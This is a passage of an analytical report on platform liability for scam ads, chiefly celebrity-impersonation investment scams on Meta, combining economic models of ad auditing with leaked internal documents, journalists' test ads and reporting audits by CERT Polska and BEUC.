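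Meta and Google do screen ads, so a prediction of no auditing is too strong. The basic model leaves out the risk that users will leave for another platform. When Hua and Spier added a rival platform, competition increased auditing, and very fierce competition could lead to more auditing than was socially worthwhile, even without liability. That version assumes users can see how carefully each platform audits before they choose one, but Facebook users cannot see how Meta reviews its ads or compare its process with a competitor's.

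The case for liability also depends on whether users can protect themselves. In another version of the model, users decide whether to buy what a firm offers. If they foresee all the harm and can observe the platform's auditing, liability is unnecessary, because the platform has to be safe to attract buyers. If they foresee none of the harm, the results and the case for liability are the same as in the basic model. Victims of celeb-bait also choose to hand over their money, but they do so because they do not foresee the loss.

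Liability can also change which platforms succeed. *Safe Harbors and the Evolution of Online Platform Markets* (Beard, Ford and Stern, 2018) found that minimal liability for pirated works gives platforms that carry them an advantage over more responsible rivals. The advertising equivalent would be a company that screens strictly and loses revenue to one that does not. A rule that applies to every platform reduces that disadvantage.

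Under a negligence rule, unlike strict liability, a platform pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Hua and Spier conclude in *Platform Liability Rules* that both rules can produce efficient precautions but affect how many people use the service. For a free service whose victims are its own users, strict liability attracts more users than negligence does, probably because users can expect compensation even if the platform was careful.

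### When liability leads to too much blocking

In Hua and Spier's basic model, a platform that bears all the harm left over after the firms have paid can audit too much, so the best level of liability is often lower. This happens because the model counts harmful firms' gains as part of social welfare, while the platform ignores whatever part of those gains it does not collect in fees. The result does not depend on the usual objection to liability, which is that a frightened platform will block honest advertisers as well. Counting harmful firms' gains makes sense for a risky but useful product, but much less sense for outright theft. If the gains that harmful firms keep are left out, full liability produces exactly the right amount of auditing in this model.

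False positives strengthen the case for liability in Hua and Spier's model, where auditing blocks some safe firms by mistake. Each mistake costs the platform revenue, so it has less incentive to audit, and the best level of liability is at least as high as it would be without these mistakes. This result assumes that the platform charges safe firms everything they gain from advertising, so it bears the whole loss when it wrongly blocks one.

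Grimmelmann and Zhang assume the opposite, that all content has some benefit to society beyond what the platform earns from it. A fully liable platform then removes too much, because it removes an item once the expected harm exceeds its own revenue from that item, even if the harm is still smaller than the total benefit. A platform with complete immunity hosts anything profitable, however harmful, and so removes too little.

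The two models differ mainly in how much of an honest advertiser's value the platform collects. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an honest advertiser 500 in lost profit that the platform does not bear. Adding this to C in the threshold formula gives 800/1,700, or 47%, when everyone's losses count. A platform that bears all the victims' losses but none of the advertiser's would ban at 25%, which is too low. A law could correct this by making the platform bear only about 44% of the harm to victims, or by making it compensate the advertisers it wrongly bans.

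For ads, the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. Businesses advertise because they expect to gain more than they pay, so a wrongful ban causes them a loss that the platform doesn't share. But an ad for a trading app is less valuable to the rest of society than much of the speech that critics of liability want to protect, and the advertiser can often buy space elsewhere.

Grimmelmann and Zhang also simplify their model by assuming that content becomes less profitable for the platform as it becomes more likely to be harmful. That fits spam well but celeb-bait poorly, because scammers who earn thousands from each victim can afford to bid high. Hua and Spier's assumption that harmful firms gain more from reaching users is closer to this case. If the riskiest ads are also the most profitable, a platform with immunity has even less reason to remove them.

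Lefouili and Madio add that a platform is most likely to remove lawful material when it faces large damages for leaving something up and little chance of a lawsuit for taking it down. In *Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, a marketplace that has to screen for counterfeits may raise its commission, which can give genuine brand owners less reason to innovate. By the same logic, a liable ad platform might pass its costs on to the honest advertisers it meant to protect from fraudulent competitors.

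### Charging suspected scammers more

A platform could also keep a suspected scammer and charge it more for ads, as Meta does with penalty bids. Hua and Spier exclude this option from their model, but they note that charging detected harmful firms more would strengthen the platform's incentive to keep them, so the law would need to impose more liability to offset that incentive.

The threshold formula gives the same result. At s = 0.2, the threshold for a ban is 75%. If the platform adds a surcharge of 50 for suspicious advertisers and those advertisers keep buying the same number of ads, R rises from 100 to 150 and the threshold rises to 87.5%. With a surcharge of 100, the platform no longer gains from banning any advertiser it isn't certain is a scammer.

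The surcharge should also reduce the number of ads that suspected scammers buy, because they will lose some auctions or find the fraud unprofitable. Users are then safer than if the platform had done nothing, though less safe than if it had banned the scammers. How much safer depends on the scammers' profit margins, because those who make the most from each victim can best afford to keep advertising.

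*Audited Auctions* (2026) describes a more direct way to use price. Its auctions add a penalty that the bidder cannot manipulate, based on the harm the bidder causes others. An advertiser takes part only if the ad is worth more to it than the penalty, so a harmful enough advertiser stays out. To deter a scammer, however, the penalty must exceed the proceeds of the fraud, and the audit must be accurate enough to identify who should pay. The paper leaves imperfect audits and limited auditing capacity to future work.

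## What Meta's internal documents say about its enforcement

The best evidence that Meta knowingly let suspicious advertisers through comes from internal documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the prize-winning stories. Staff in Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety departments wrote the documents between 2021 and 2025. Most of their figures cover scams of every kind, and many also cover illegal gambling and banned goods, so very few apply to celeb-bait alone.

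### Who chose the documents

Reuters obtained the documents from several sources, who chose what to pass on, and its reporters then selected what to quote. The public has therefore seen mainly sentences and figures in news stories, without the surrounding pages.

Officials have since repeated the figures often, but took them from the same stories. The Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, cited Reuters when it asked Meta about its revenue from scams. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, and its Attorney General's Office also cited Reuters in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed in California in May, is based on public documents and an investigation by the county's lawyers.

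The Wall Street Journal also reviewed internal Meta documents, which may overlap with those seen by Reuters. It reported, in a passage that the county quotes, that Meta had put avoiding wrongful ad removals ahead of safety.

Meta treats the documents as genuine but disputes what they show. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that they gave a selective and distorted view. In a longer version of this reply, which the technology newsletter Platformer printed in *Meta has a scam problem*, the company objected that the documents cover its efforts to measure the problem and not everything it did in response. This is a fair point about the estimates, since a company that measures fraud carefully will produce more embarrassing documents than one that doesn't measure it, but it is a weaker answer to the documents that set limits on enforcement.

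### How much money and how many ads

Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. Meta told Platformer that fraud made up less than 10% of revenue, which is consistent with the projection because the 10.1% also included gambling and banned goods.

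Meta's staff separately estimated that users saw "higher risk" scam ads, the ones with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta has 3.56 billion daily users, according to the County of Santa Clara, so the average user would see such ads about four times a day.

Exposure varies widely around that average. According to the documents, Meta's personalisation system tends to show more scam ads to people who click on them. Someone who clicks on a fake Elon Musk interview could therefore see many more such ads than someone who ignores it.

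Stone said Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 by early November, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reported that Stone gave a newer figure of more than 159 million removals when he called the state's lawsuit "unfounded". Removals can't be compared with the 15 billion daily views, because an ad may get no views or millions before Meta removes it.

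In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. They didn't record why, and what fraudsters say in forums is weak evidence of how many ads get through. But Google also faces cloaking and deepfakes, so if the difference is real, it suggests that the limits of detection explain only part of Meta's problem.

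### Legal risk and expected fines

The figure closest to impersonation comes from November 2024, when Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or consumer brand. The category also includes ads with other signs of deceit, and Reuters gave no separate figure for celeb-bait. The $3.5 billion figure is equivalent to $7 billion a year, the same as the estimate for "higher risk" ads, so the two categories probably overlap heavily and adding them together would be a mistake.

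According to the document, this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads. Elsewhere, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, which it would earn back from these ads in about seven weeks. In the threshold model, the platform gains from banning scammers only if the harm it has to pay for exceeds the revenue they bring in. Fines of $1 billion are far smaller than that revenue, even if banning all these advertisers would have avoided the fines completely.

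Possible rules in Europe and Britain would make Meta liable for its users' scam losses. One internal analysis estimated that such rules could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, more than a year's worldwide revenue from the high-risk ads.

The $1 billion estimate may also be out of date. If the European Commission confirms its provisional finding against Meta, it could fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*), or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a data privacy case. That case did not involve scam ads, but it suggests that a large technology company can badly underestimate its legal exposure.

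According to the same November 2024 document, Meta's leadership had decided to do more to vet advertisers only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy.

### The ban threshold

Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems calculate at least a 95% probability of fraud. A likely scammer with a lower score can keep advertising but pays more for ads. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025), which sued Meta that December, describes this as keeping advertisers with a fraud probability as high as 94%.

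That is a reasonable reading of the rule, although Meta can still reject individual ads from a suspected scammer. But nobody outside the company knows how many advertisers score between, say, 80% and 94%, or how many of them are scammers.

Reuters quoted no specific defence of the 95% figure from Meta. The obvious defence is that a lower threshold would hurt too many honest businesses, which would fit the Journal's account of a company anxious to avoid wrongful removals. This defence is weaker for new accounts, because an internal Meta analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products.

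In the earlier example, the classifier blocked more honest ads than scams because only 1% of ads were scams. If 700 of every 1,000 new advertisers were bad, the same classifier would block 630 of them and only three honest advertisers. The share of actual scammers was presumably lower, since selling a low-quality product isn't fraud, but it would have to be close to 1% for the classifier to block as many honest advertisers as scammers. Stone said that Meta routinely disables bad new accounts, some on the day they are created.

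### Strikes

Advertisers could also keep their accounts after repeated violations. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some bigger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. If review catches half of a scammer's ads, the small advertiser gets about eight ads approved before its eighth flag, and the big spender gets about 500 approved before its 500th strike.

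There can be an innocent reason for allowing large advertisers more strikes. A retailer that runs 50,000 ads, 1% of which Meta flags by mistake, will have 500 strikes without doing anything wrong. That justifies looking at the rate of violations, or having someone examine the account after 20 strikes, but not waiting for 500.

Repeated flags are also evidence of fraud. Suppose that 1% of advertisers are scammers and that a scammer is 20 times as likely to be flagged as an honest advertiser. If the flags are independent, three of them raise the probability of fraud to nearly 99%, which is above Meta's own threshold. Real flags are not fully independent, since one poorly designed rule can flag the same honest business repeatedly. Even so, eight flags for financial fraud should leave little doubt about a small advertiser.

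In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them.

### The revenue guardrail and the targets

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge urged caution and noted that the allowance had to cover legitimate ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

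A better classifier will find more advertisers that meet a certainty threshold for a ban. But under a firm guardrail, the team has to stop once it has used up its allowance, however certain it is that the next advertiser is a scammer. A better classifier then helps only by wasting less of the allowance on honest businesses.

The $135 million allowance was about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned from high-risk scam ads in six months. The team could probably have removed more than 4% of those ads, because other advertisers would have taken their place. If the replacements paid 80% as much, the team could have removed ads worth $675 million, or about 19% of the total, for a net revenue loss of $135 million.

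The company's wider targets suggest that Stone may be partly right. In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with an approach they called moderate, focused on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. They then decided to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut is 2.8 percentage points, nearly 19 times the guardrail. A firm limit of 0.15% on all enforcement would have made that target very hard to reach, unless Meta expected other advertisers to replace almost all the lost revenue. The guardrail may have been a forecast, or a limit on one team.

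The County of Santa Clara points out that Meta could meet the targets by increasing its total revenue, without reducing the number of scam ads. The table below applies each target to a whole year. It uses Meta's actual revenue for 2024 and 2025 and assumes 22% annual growth after that, the same rate as in 2025.

| Year | Share from scams and banned goods | Total revenue | Revenue from scams and banned goods |
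|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% (estimate) | $164.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 7.3% (target) | $201 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | 6% (target) | $246 billion (assumed) | $14.7 billion |
| 2027 | 5.8% (target) | $300 billion (assumed) | $17.4 billion |

On these assumptions, Meta could meet every target and still earn more from banned ads in 2027 than in 2024. Banned ads would make up a smaller proportion of the ads users see, which would be some improvement, but the total number of victims might not fall.

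Other staff were more ambitious. A 2024 document describes "large goals" for 2025, with hopes of cutting scam ads by up to half in some markets. Meta intended to reduce the problem, but it also worried that abruptly losing revenue from scam ads would upset its business projections.

### Ads that stay up while they wait for review

Meta protects some advertisers' ads from automated removal. Facebook and Instagram are blocked in China, but Chinese companies can use them to advertise to people in other countries. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of roughly 10%. When Meta's systems flag an ad from one of these agencies' accounts, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which may take days or never happen. Meta's staff called this protection "mistake prevention" or "whitelisting".

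When a decision about ads was in doubt, Meta kept the ads running during the extra review. Staff recognised the problem, and one wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to achieve their aims "by gaining massive impressions". Extra review is sensible if it prevents a serious mistake, and Meta could have paused the ads during it, though honest clients of the agencies would have lost some sales.

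The protection also reached people Meta had never vetted. The large agencies shared their accounts with smaller ones, which found their own clients. A Reuters reporter later ran test ads through accounts of this kind. One official partner, Yinolink, advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with ordinary agents.

Stone said that over 18 months Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them, and that it cuts commissions for partners who place too many bad ads. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive who ran its business integrity operations, suggested that Meta could more simply measure how many violations came from each agency and drop the worst ones.

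### Penalty bids

In 2024 Meta introduced penalty bids, which make likely scammers below the ban threshold pay more to win an auction.

In a simplified auction, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the next bid. If a suspected scammer bids 10 and Meta applies a penalty of 3, the bid counts as 7. Against a rival who bids 6, the suspect still wins but pays 9 instead of 6. Against a rival who bids 8, the suspect loses, and Meta receives 7 from the rival instead of 8 from the suspect. The penalty therefore earns Meta 3 more in the first case and 1 less in the second.

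The penalty can also reduce revenue when the suspect would have lost anyway. A rival who bids 12 would normally pay 10 to beat the suspect, but pays only 7 with the penalty. The table adds this case and shows what would happen if Meta banned the suspect, assuming a third advertiser always bids 5.

| Rival's bid | Meta receives with no action | With a penalty of 3 | With a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (scam ad runs) | 9 (scam ad runs) | 5 |
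| 8 | 8 (scam ad runs) | 7 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 23 | 15 |

If the three auctions are equally common, the penalty halves the number of scam ads and costs Meta about 4% of its revenue from the auctions. A ban stops both scam ads but costs Meta about 38% of that revenue.

This fits what Meta reported. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. Meta hasn't published the size of either change. The result could be different with other rivals. For example, in the first two auctions alone, the penalty would have raised Meta's revenue from 14 to 16.

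The Consumer Federation of America, which has also sued Meta, draws a harsher conclusion. KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* quotes it as saying that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes". This is true of the auctions that a suspect advertiser still wins, but not overall if Stone's account of the tests is right. Critics have a stronger argument when they compare the penalty with a ban. Meta loses much less revenue by charging suspect advertisers higher prices than it would by removing them, and people still see some of their ads.

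The leaked figures suggest that a penalty would do little to deter the most profitable scams. If the estimates of $7 billion a year and 15 billion views a day describe the same ads, Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand views. The call centres in the earlier leak took an average of about $8,600 from each victim, enough to buy nearly seven million views at that price. Even if affiliates and staff take most of the money, paying 50% more for ads would hardly deter such a business. In the real auction, users who have clicked on scam ads before may also have estimated action rates high enough to outweigh the penalty.

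Meta also used penalties when it had little doubt that an advertiser was breaking its rules. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices, and it charged the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but did not say when. Reuters tried to visit the company's listed address and found that the address didn't exist.

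### Scams that the rules did not cover

Some ads stayed up because they broke no written rule. In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% of them, about 34, violated its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included fake concert tickets, designer goods at 80% off and job ads from people impersonating representatives of major technology companies.

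In April 2025, staff found $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency ads from an account impersonating Canada's prime minister. One of them wrote, "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

If reviewers label an ad as acceptable because no rule forbids it, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to accept similar ads, and a more accurate classifier will learn this more reliably. This problem is separate from having a weak classifier or a high threshold. The written rules may be narrow because reviewers in many countries have to apply them consistently and "too good to be true" is hard to define, but an account that falsely claims to belong to a head of government doesn't seem like a hard case.

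The gap also affects the revenue estimates. Stone said the 10.1% figure included many legitimate ads, but if it counted only ads that broke Meta's rules, it also left out scams like most of those in the Singapore sample. The first error would make the figure too high and the second too low, and the reporting doesn't give enough information to tell which is larger.

### Staffing and the priority given to celebrities

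In 2022 Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem of poor user experience, and staff complained of a "lack of investment" in automated detection. Meta made an exception for fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands. It directed staff to focus mainly on them because their scams might upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce engagement and revenue.

Commercial pressure can therefore lead to more enforcement as well as less. A celebrity with millions of followers or a brand with a large advertising budget can hurt Meta more than a defrauded pensioner can, so general figures on Meta's tolerance of scams may overstate its tolerance of celeb-bait. Giving celeb-bait priority didn't solve the problem, however, since the high-risk revenue reported two years later still included ads that impersonated public figures.

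Layoffs soon hindered Meta's enforcement. By the first half of 2023, Meta had dismissed everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about misuse of their brands. It was also devoting so many resources to virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and merely "keep the lights on". Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said that Meta had substantially increased the number of staff working on scam advertising in recent years.

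Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The staff's goal was to reduce this to 75%. These reports concerned messages, not ads, but they are relevant to Meta's claim that falling user reports show progress. As Platformer observed, a decline in reports is less reassuring when the company has failed to act on so many valid ones. Users may stop reporting scams if they learn that it achieves nothing.

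### What the documents reveal about motive

The clearest statement of motive is in an exchange between Meta employees in May 2025. Staff had found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts placed $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in one month, mostly through accounts with partner protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners who controlled the accounts, and a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high".

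The enforcement team proposed closing a smaller group of accounts that ran $2.8 million of the harmful ads a month. Human reviewers had found that nearly everything in these accounts was banned. Before closing even these, the team wanted to check that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Better detection would not have changed this decision, because Meta had already found the ads and human reviewers had checked many of them. Fear of blocking honest businesses can't explain it either, at least for the accounts that reviewers had examined. Revenue also influenced other decisions, including Meta's refusal to pay an estimated $2 billion to verify all its advertisers and its disbanding of a China team that had roughly halved the share of banned ads there.

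The evidence fits a company that wanted fewer scams but limited how much money it would give up to remove them and how quickly it would act. Meta set targets for reducing banned ads and, if Stone's account is correct, accepted a small loss from penalty bids. It warned investors in public filings that its efforts against illicit advertising reduce revenue. The evidence doesn't show that Meta wanted scam ads, or that revenue explains every weak rule.

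The most damaging documents concern advertisers whom Meta had already flagged. In September 2026, Meta argued in court that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of preventing users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). No ad system could keep such a promise, but Meta could have removed many of the flagged advertisers even with enforcement that was far from perfect.

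The reason for the 95% threshold is still unknown. The documents end in 2025. Meta has since expanded advertiser verification and may have changed the threshold.

More seriously, the County of Santa Clara alleges that Meta can raise or lower the threshold to smooth its earnings or meet revenue targets. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. Internal records of when the threshold changed and who asked for the change could show whether the allegation is true, if the court orders Meta to produce them.

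## Tests in which investigators submitted or reported ads

Outsiders can't see the score Meta's classifier gives an ad, but they can submit or report ads and observe the result. Journalists have bought suspicious ads to test the review done before an ad runs. Security experts and consumer groups have reported scam ads that were already running to test how platforms respond.

### Ads bought through agency accounts

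In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz set up a flimsy website and some Facebook pages for an invented business and tried to advertise an investment that no honest firm could offer. His ads showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at a computer and asked viewers if they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The Pulitzer Prizes republished his account of the test.

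Horwitz rented access to accounts that belonged to large Chinese agencies, whose flagged ads stay up until a person reviews them. He went through three smaller resellers, two of which Meta listed as "Badged Partners" in its public directory. All three asked whether he intended to follow Meta's rules. After he said he didn't and showed them his ad, they charged him a slightly higher commission. Each account cost $30 or less to open, payable in cryptocurrency. A representative of one reseller, Bluefocus, later told Reuters that the company doesn't run banned ads.

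The ads began to change from "In Review" to "Active" within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil over a week, on a budget of about $300. After four days they had received well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who wrote to him that he was a reporter.

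If one inquiry in 14 led to a deposit and each victim lost about $8,600, as the leaked call-centre data suggest, a real scammer would have got two or three victims and more than $20,000 from the 36 inquiries. This estimate is rough because an inquiry isn't quite the same as a registration, but it suggests that a scammer can still profit when many ads are rejected for each one that gets through.

Meta's classifier may have missed the ads, or it may have flagged them and Meta left them running because they came from protected accounts. In an early test without an agency, Horwitz found that Meta's systems immediately shut down a flagged ad, which makes the second explanation more likely. But he gives few details of that test, and a new account may look more suspicious than an established agency's even without any formal protection.

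After Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted the partner directory and said it was reviewing the programme and some partners. Its spokesman said Meta prohibits its Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers.

Meta had already paid for a similar investigation. Propellerfish, a London consultancy, sent a mystery shopper to people in China who specialise in placing ads, and concluded that buying an account was "trivially easy". It also found TikTok "stricter" than Meta and reported that Google required thorough identity checks. That comparison seems to rest more on what would-be abusers believed than on ads placed on the three platforms.

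### The wording Meta's AI tool suggested

On lawyers' advice, Horwitz had limited his text to the question about returns. Before he published the ads, a Meta feature called Advantage+ offered him ten AI-generated alternatives, some with AI-generated people. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta suggested that he authorise all the versions so its platform could test them and spend his money on the ones that performed best. He declined, partly because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rule against false statements.

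The tool turned Horwitz's question into a promise about a system that didn't exist. A model trained to write persuasive ads will pick up the language of get-rich-quick offers, so this need not reflect any intention to help scammers. But it suggests that Meta had not given the tool an effective check against the company's advertising rules. Horwitz never submitted the alternatives, so we can't tell whether ad review would have stopped them.

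Automatic variants could also make detection harder, because a scammer who accepts ten versions of every ad gives the platform ten texts and pictures to match instead of one. Who wrote the ad also matters legally, because Section 230, the US law that shields platforms, covers content that others supply. Meta's AI tools became an issue in *Bouck v. Meta*.

### A similar ad in Britain and Australia

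Horwitz could not aim his ads at Taiwan or Singapore, where the law requires Meta to verify advertisers. Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (March 2026) later compared Britain and Australia. A reporter created another ad promising returns of 10% a week and tried to run it on Facebook in both countries. Both times, Meta asked the advertiser to tick a box if the ad was for financial services, and the reporter left it empty, as a scammer would.

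In Britain, Meta approved the ad without further scrutiny, and Reuters withdrew it shortly afterwards. In Australia, Meta blocked the ad and asked for proof that the financial regulator had authorised the advertiser. At the time, Meta risked a large fine in Australia for failing to detect scams, but no fine in Britain.

The company, the offer, the language and the missing declaration were the same in both countries. Meta evidently had software that could recognise an undeclared financial ad in English. Its rules were also similar on paper, because in 2022 it had promised to accept financial ads in Britain only from firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority. It is therefore hard to explain the British approval by the limits of detection alone.

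Meta also needed only to suspect that the Australian ad was financial, rather than decide whether it was a scam, and could then leave the advertiser to prove that it had a licence. A platform can ask for a licence at a much lower probability of fraud than it would require for a ban, because an honest firm can show its licence and keep advertising. This avoids much of the trade-off between false positives and false negatives, though honest advertisers have to do some paperwork.

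But one ad per country is very little evidence. If Meta treated both countries identically and blocked half of all such ads at random, there would still be a 25% chance of an approval in Britain and a block in Australia. If Reuters had submitted five ads in each country and got the same split every time, the chance of that result under identical treatment would have been at most one in 1,024. The ads and accounts would have to differ, because a system that recognises one ad will probably recognise an exact copy. Reuters also doesn't say which ad it submitted first or whether both came from the same account, and either could affect the outcome.

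Meta told Reuters that it caught the Australian ad because it had improved how it verifies financial advertisers there, but it didn't explain what the improvements were. I think such improvements would be stronger evidence of a real difference than the test itself.

The threat of a fine is the obvious explanation for that difference, but a company may also test a new system in one country before extending it to others. Meta said it was working on safeguards that would work globally.

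Neither test shows how much strict review harms honest advertisers. To measure that, a tester would also have to submit legitimate ads and count how many the Australian system blocked.

### Why the test ads did not impersonate anyone

None of the ads that Reuters bought showed a celebrity. A fake endorsement is itself a false statement, which Reuters' rules forbid, and a reporter who copied a working scam closely enough could commit the same offence as the scammer. A fake endorsement could also damage the reputation of the person shown, and viewers might act on it before the tester could withdraw the ad.

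The ads therefore lacked most of the features that distinguish celeb-bait, such as the famous face, the fake news article and the cloaked landing page. Meta might approve real celeb-bait less often than these ads, because face matching could catch the celebrity's face, or more often, because a professional scammer would hide the incriminating page and probably not promise an impossible return in the ad itself. The tests are better evidence of how Meta handles crude investment ads than of how often it approves celeb-bait.

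A broadcaster could run a more realistic test by using one of its own presenters in the ad, with the presenter's permission. An image doesn't show whether the person consented, so the classifier would receive the same evidence as in a real scam. The broadcaster could withdraw the ad as soon as Meta approved it, as Reuters did in Britain, although any false financial claim would still be a legal concern.

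### Reporting scam ads in Poland

Investigators can test user reporting with ads that scammers have already made, so they don't need to create their own. From January to November 2024, CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security incident response team, used a standard Facebook account to report 122 ads that it considered fraudulent. Meta removed 10, left 106 up and gave no answer about the other six, according to CERT Polska's *Ad fraud on large online platforms* (2024).

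Many ads of this kind were celeb-bait. CERT Polska had seen more than 139 public figures in them, sometimes in altered pictures that showed the person beaten or in hospital. It doesn't state how many of the 122 ads used a celebrity. Because it chose the ads itself, the results don't give a removal rate for scam ads in general.

The figures are also older than they may appear, since CERT Polska published them in Polish on 25 November 2024. Reuters' *Poland Asks EU to Fine Meta €250m* (2026) reported that Poland's digital affairs minister asked the EU in August 2026 to fine Meta €250 million. His letter relied on the same 122 ads. InternetUA's *Польща просить Єврокомісію оштрафувати Meta на 250 млн євро за шахрайську рекламу* (2026) repeated the numbers without a date. Interia Biznes' *Meta zaostrza walkę z oszustwami. Tak odpowiada na zarzuty Gawkowskiego* (2026) reported that Meta responded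 that month with an improved AI system against scam ads in Poland and full verification of financial advertisers there. A new test might therefore produce different results.

CERT Polska found that the scammers used cloaking against visitors from Facebook's network. Some ads also had several versions, only one of which showed the scam. A reviewer who followed up a report could therefore have seen a harmless ad and a harmless page, and closed the case in good faith. This weakens Bhatia's argument in *Poland Wants Brussels to Fine Meta €250m*, a blog post for a company that sells deepfake detection, that detection was never the problem because CERT Polska had already identified every ad before Meta decided to leave it up.

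Cloaking is a weaker excuse for leaving an ad up after a national cybersecurity team has reported it. CERT Polska (2024) wrote that reports from the team and its partners had similar results to those from ordinary users. The team asked Meta to hire more Polish-speaking moderators, block accounts that repeatedly posted scams, and use CERT Polska's Warning List, a public list of malicious domains that its analysts have checked individually. With the list, Meta could block many scam links without having to get past the cloaking itself. According to Bhatia, Meta declined to use the list for automatic blocking and offered a global alternative.

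Even a successful report may come too late. Users told CERT Polska that Meta often closed their reports after seven days. In phishing campaigns, more than half of the victims enter their details within the first hour, and the last victim comes an average of 21 hours after the first. Investment scams unfold more slowly after the first contact, but removing the ad does not protect a victim who has already submitted a phone number.

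Facebook also removed a link to CERT Polska's article soon after the team posted it, and removed news outlets' articles about the findings. Meta later allowed the link again. CERT Polska gives no reason for the removals. One possible reason is that the article contained pictures of the scams and so resembled them.

### Reports to Meta, TikTok and Google

In a larger test between December 2025 and March 2026, the European consumer organisation BEUC and 13 consumer groups reported 893 ads for suspected financial scams in 13 countries. The table shows the results from BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), with percentages added.

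| Outcome | Meta | TikTok | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads reported | 503 | 360 | 30 |
| Removed after the report | 146 (29%) | 79 (22%) | 18 (60%) |
| Report rejected | 216 (43%) | 74 (21%) | 7 (23%) |
| No response | 90 (18%) | 73 (20%) | 5 (17%) |
| Ad already gone before review | 51 (10%) | 134 (37%) | 0 |

Excluding the many ads that were offline before TikTok reviewed them, Meta removed 32% of the ads reported to it and TikTok removed 35%, which is practically the same. With those ads included, TikTok appears to have removed a smaller share than Meta. The 35% figure relies on TikTok's own statement that the ads were offline, and in one French case the ad still seemed to be online.

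Google removed a larger share of the ads reported to it, but this result is based on only 30 ads. Given sampling error alone, its true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The groups also reported different ads to each company, so Google may have received clearer cases.

The examples in BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers Annex* (2026) are mostly offers of quick loans and trading profits, with few signs of celebrity impersonation. Some of the decisions about these ads are hard to understand. Meta removed an ad for "clear analysis and accurate trading decisions" but rejected a trusted flagger's report about an ad that invited people to imagine a passive income of €30,000 a month. Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise under EU law.

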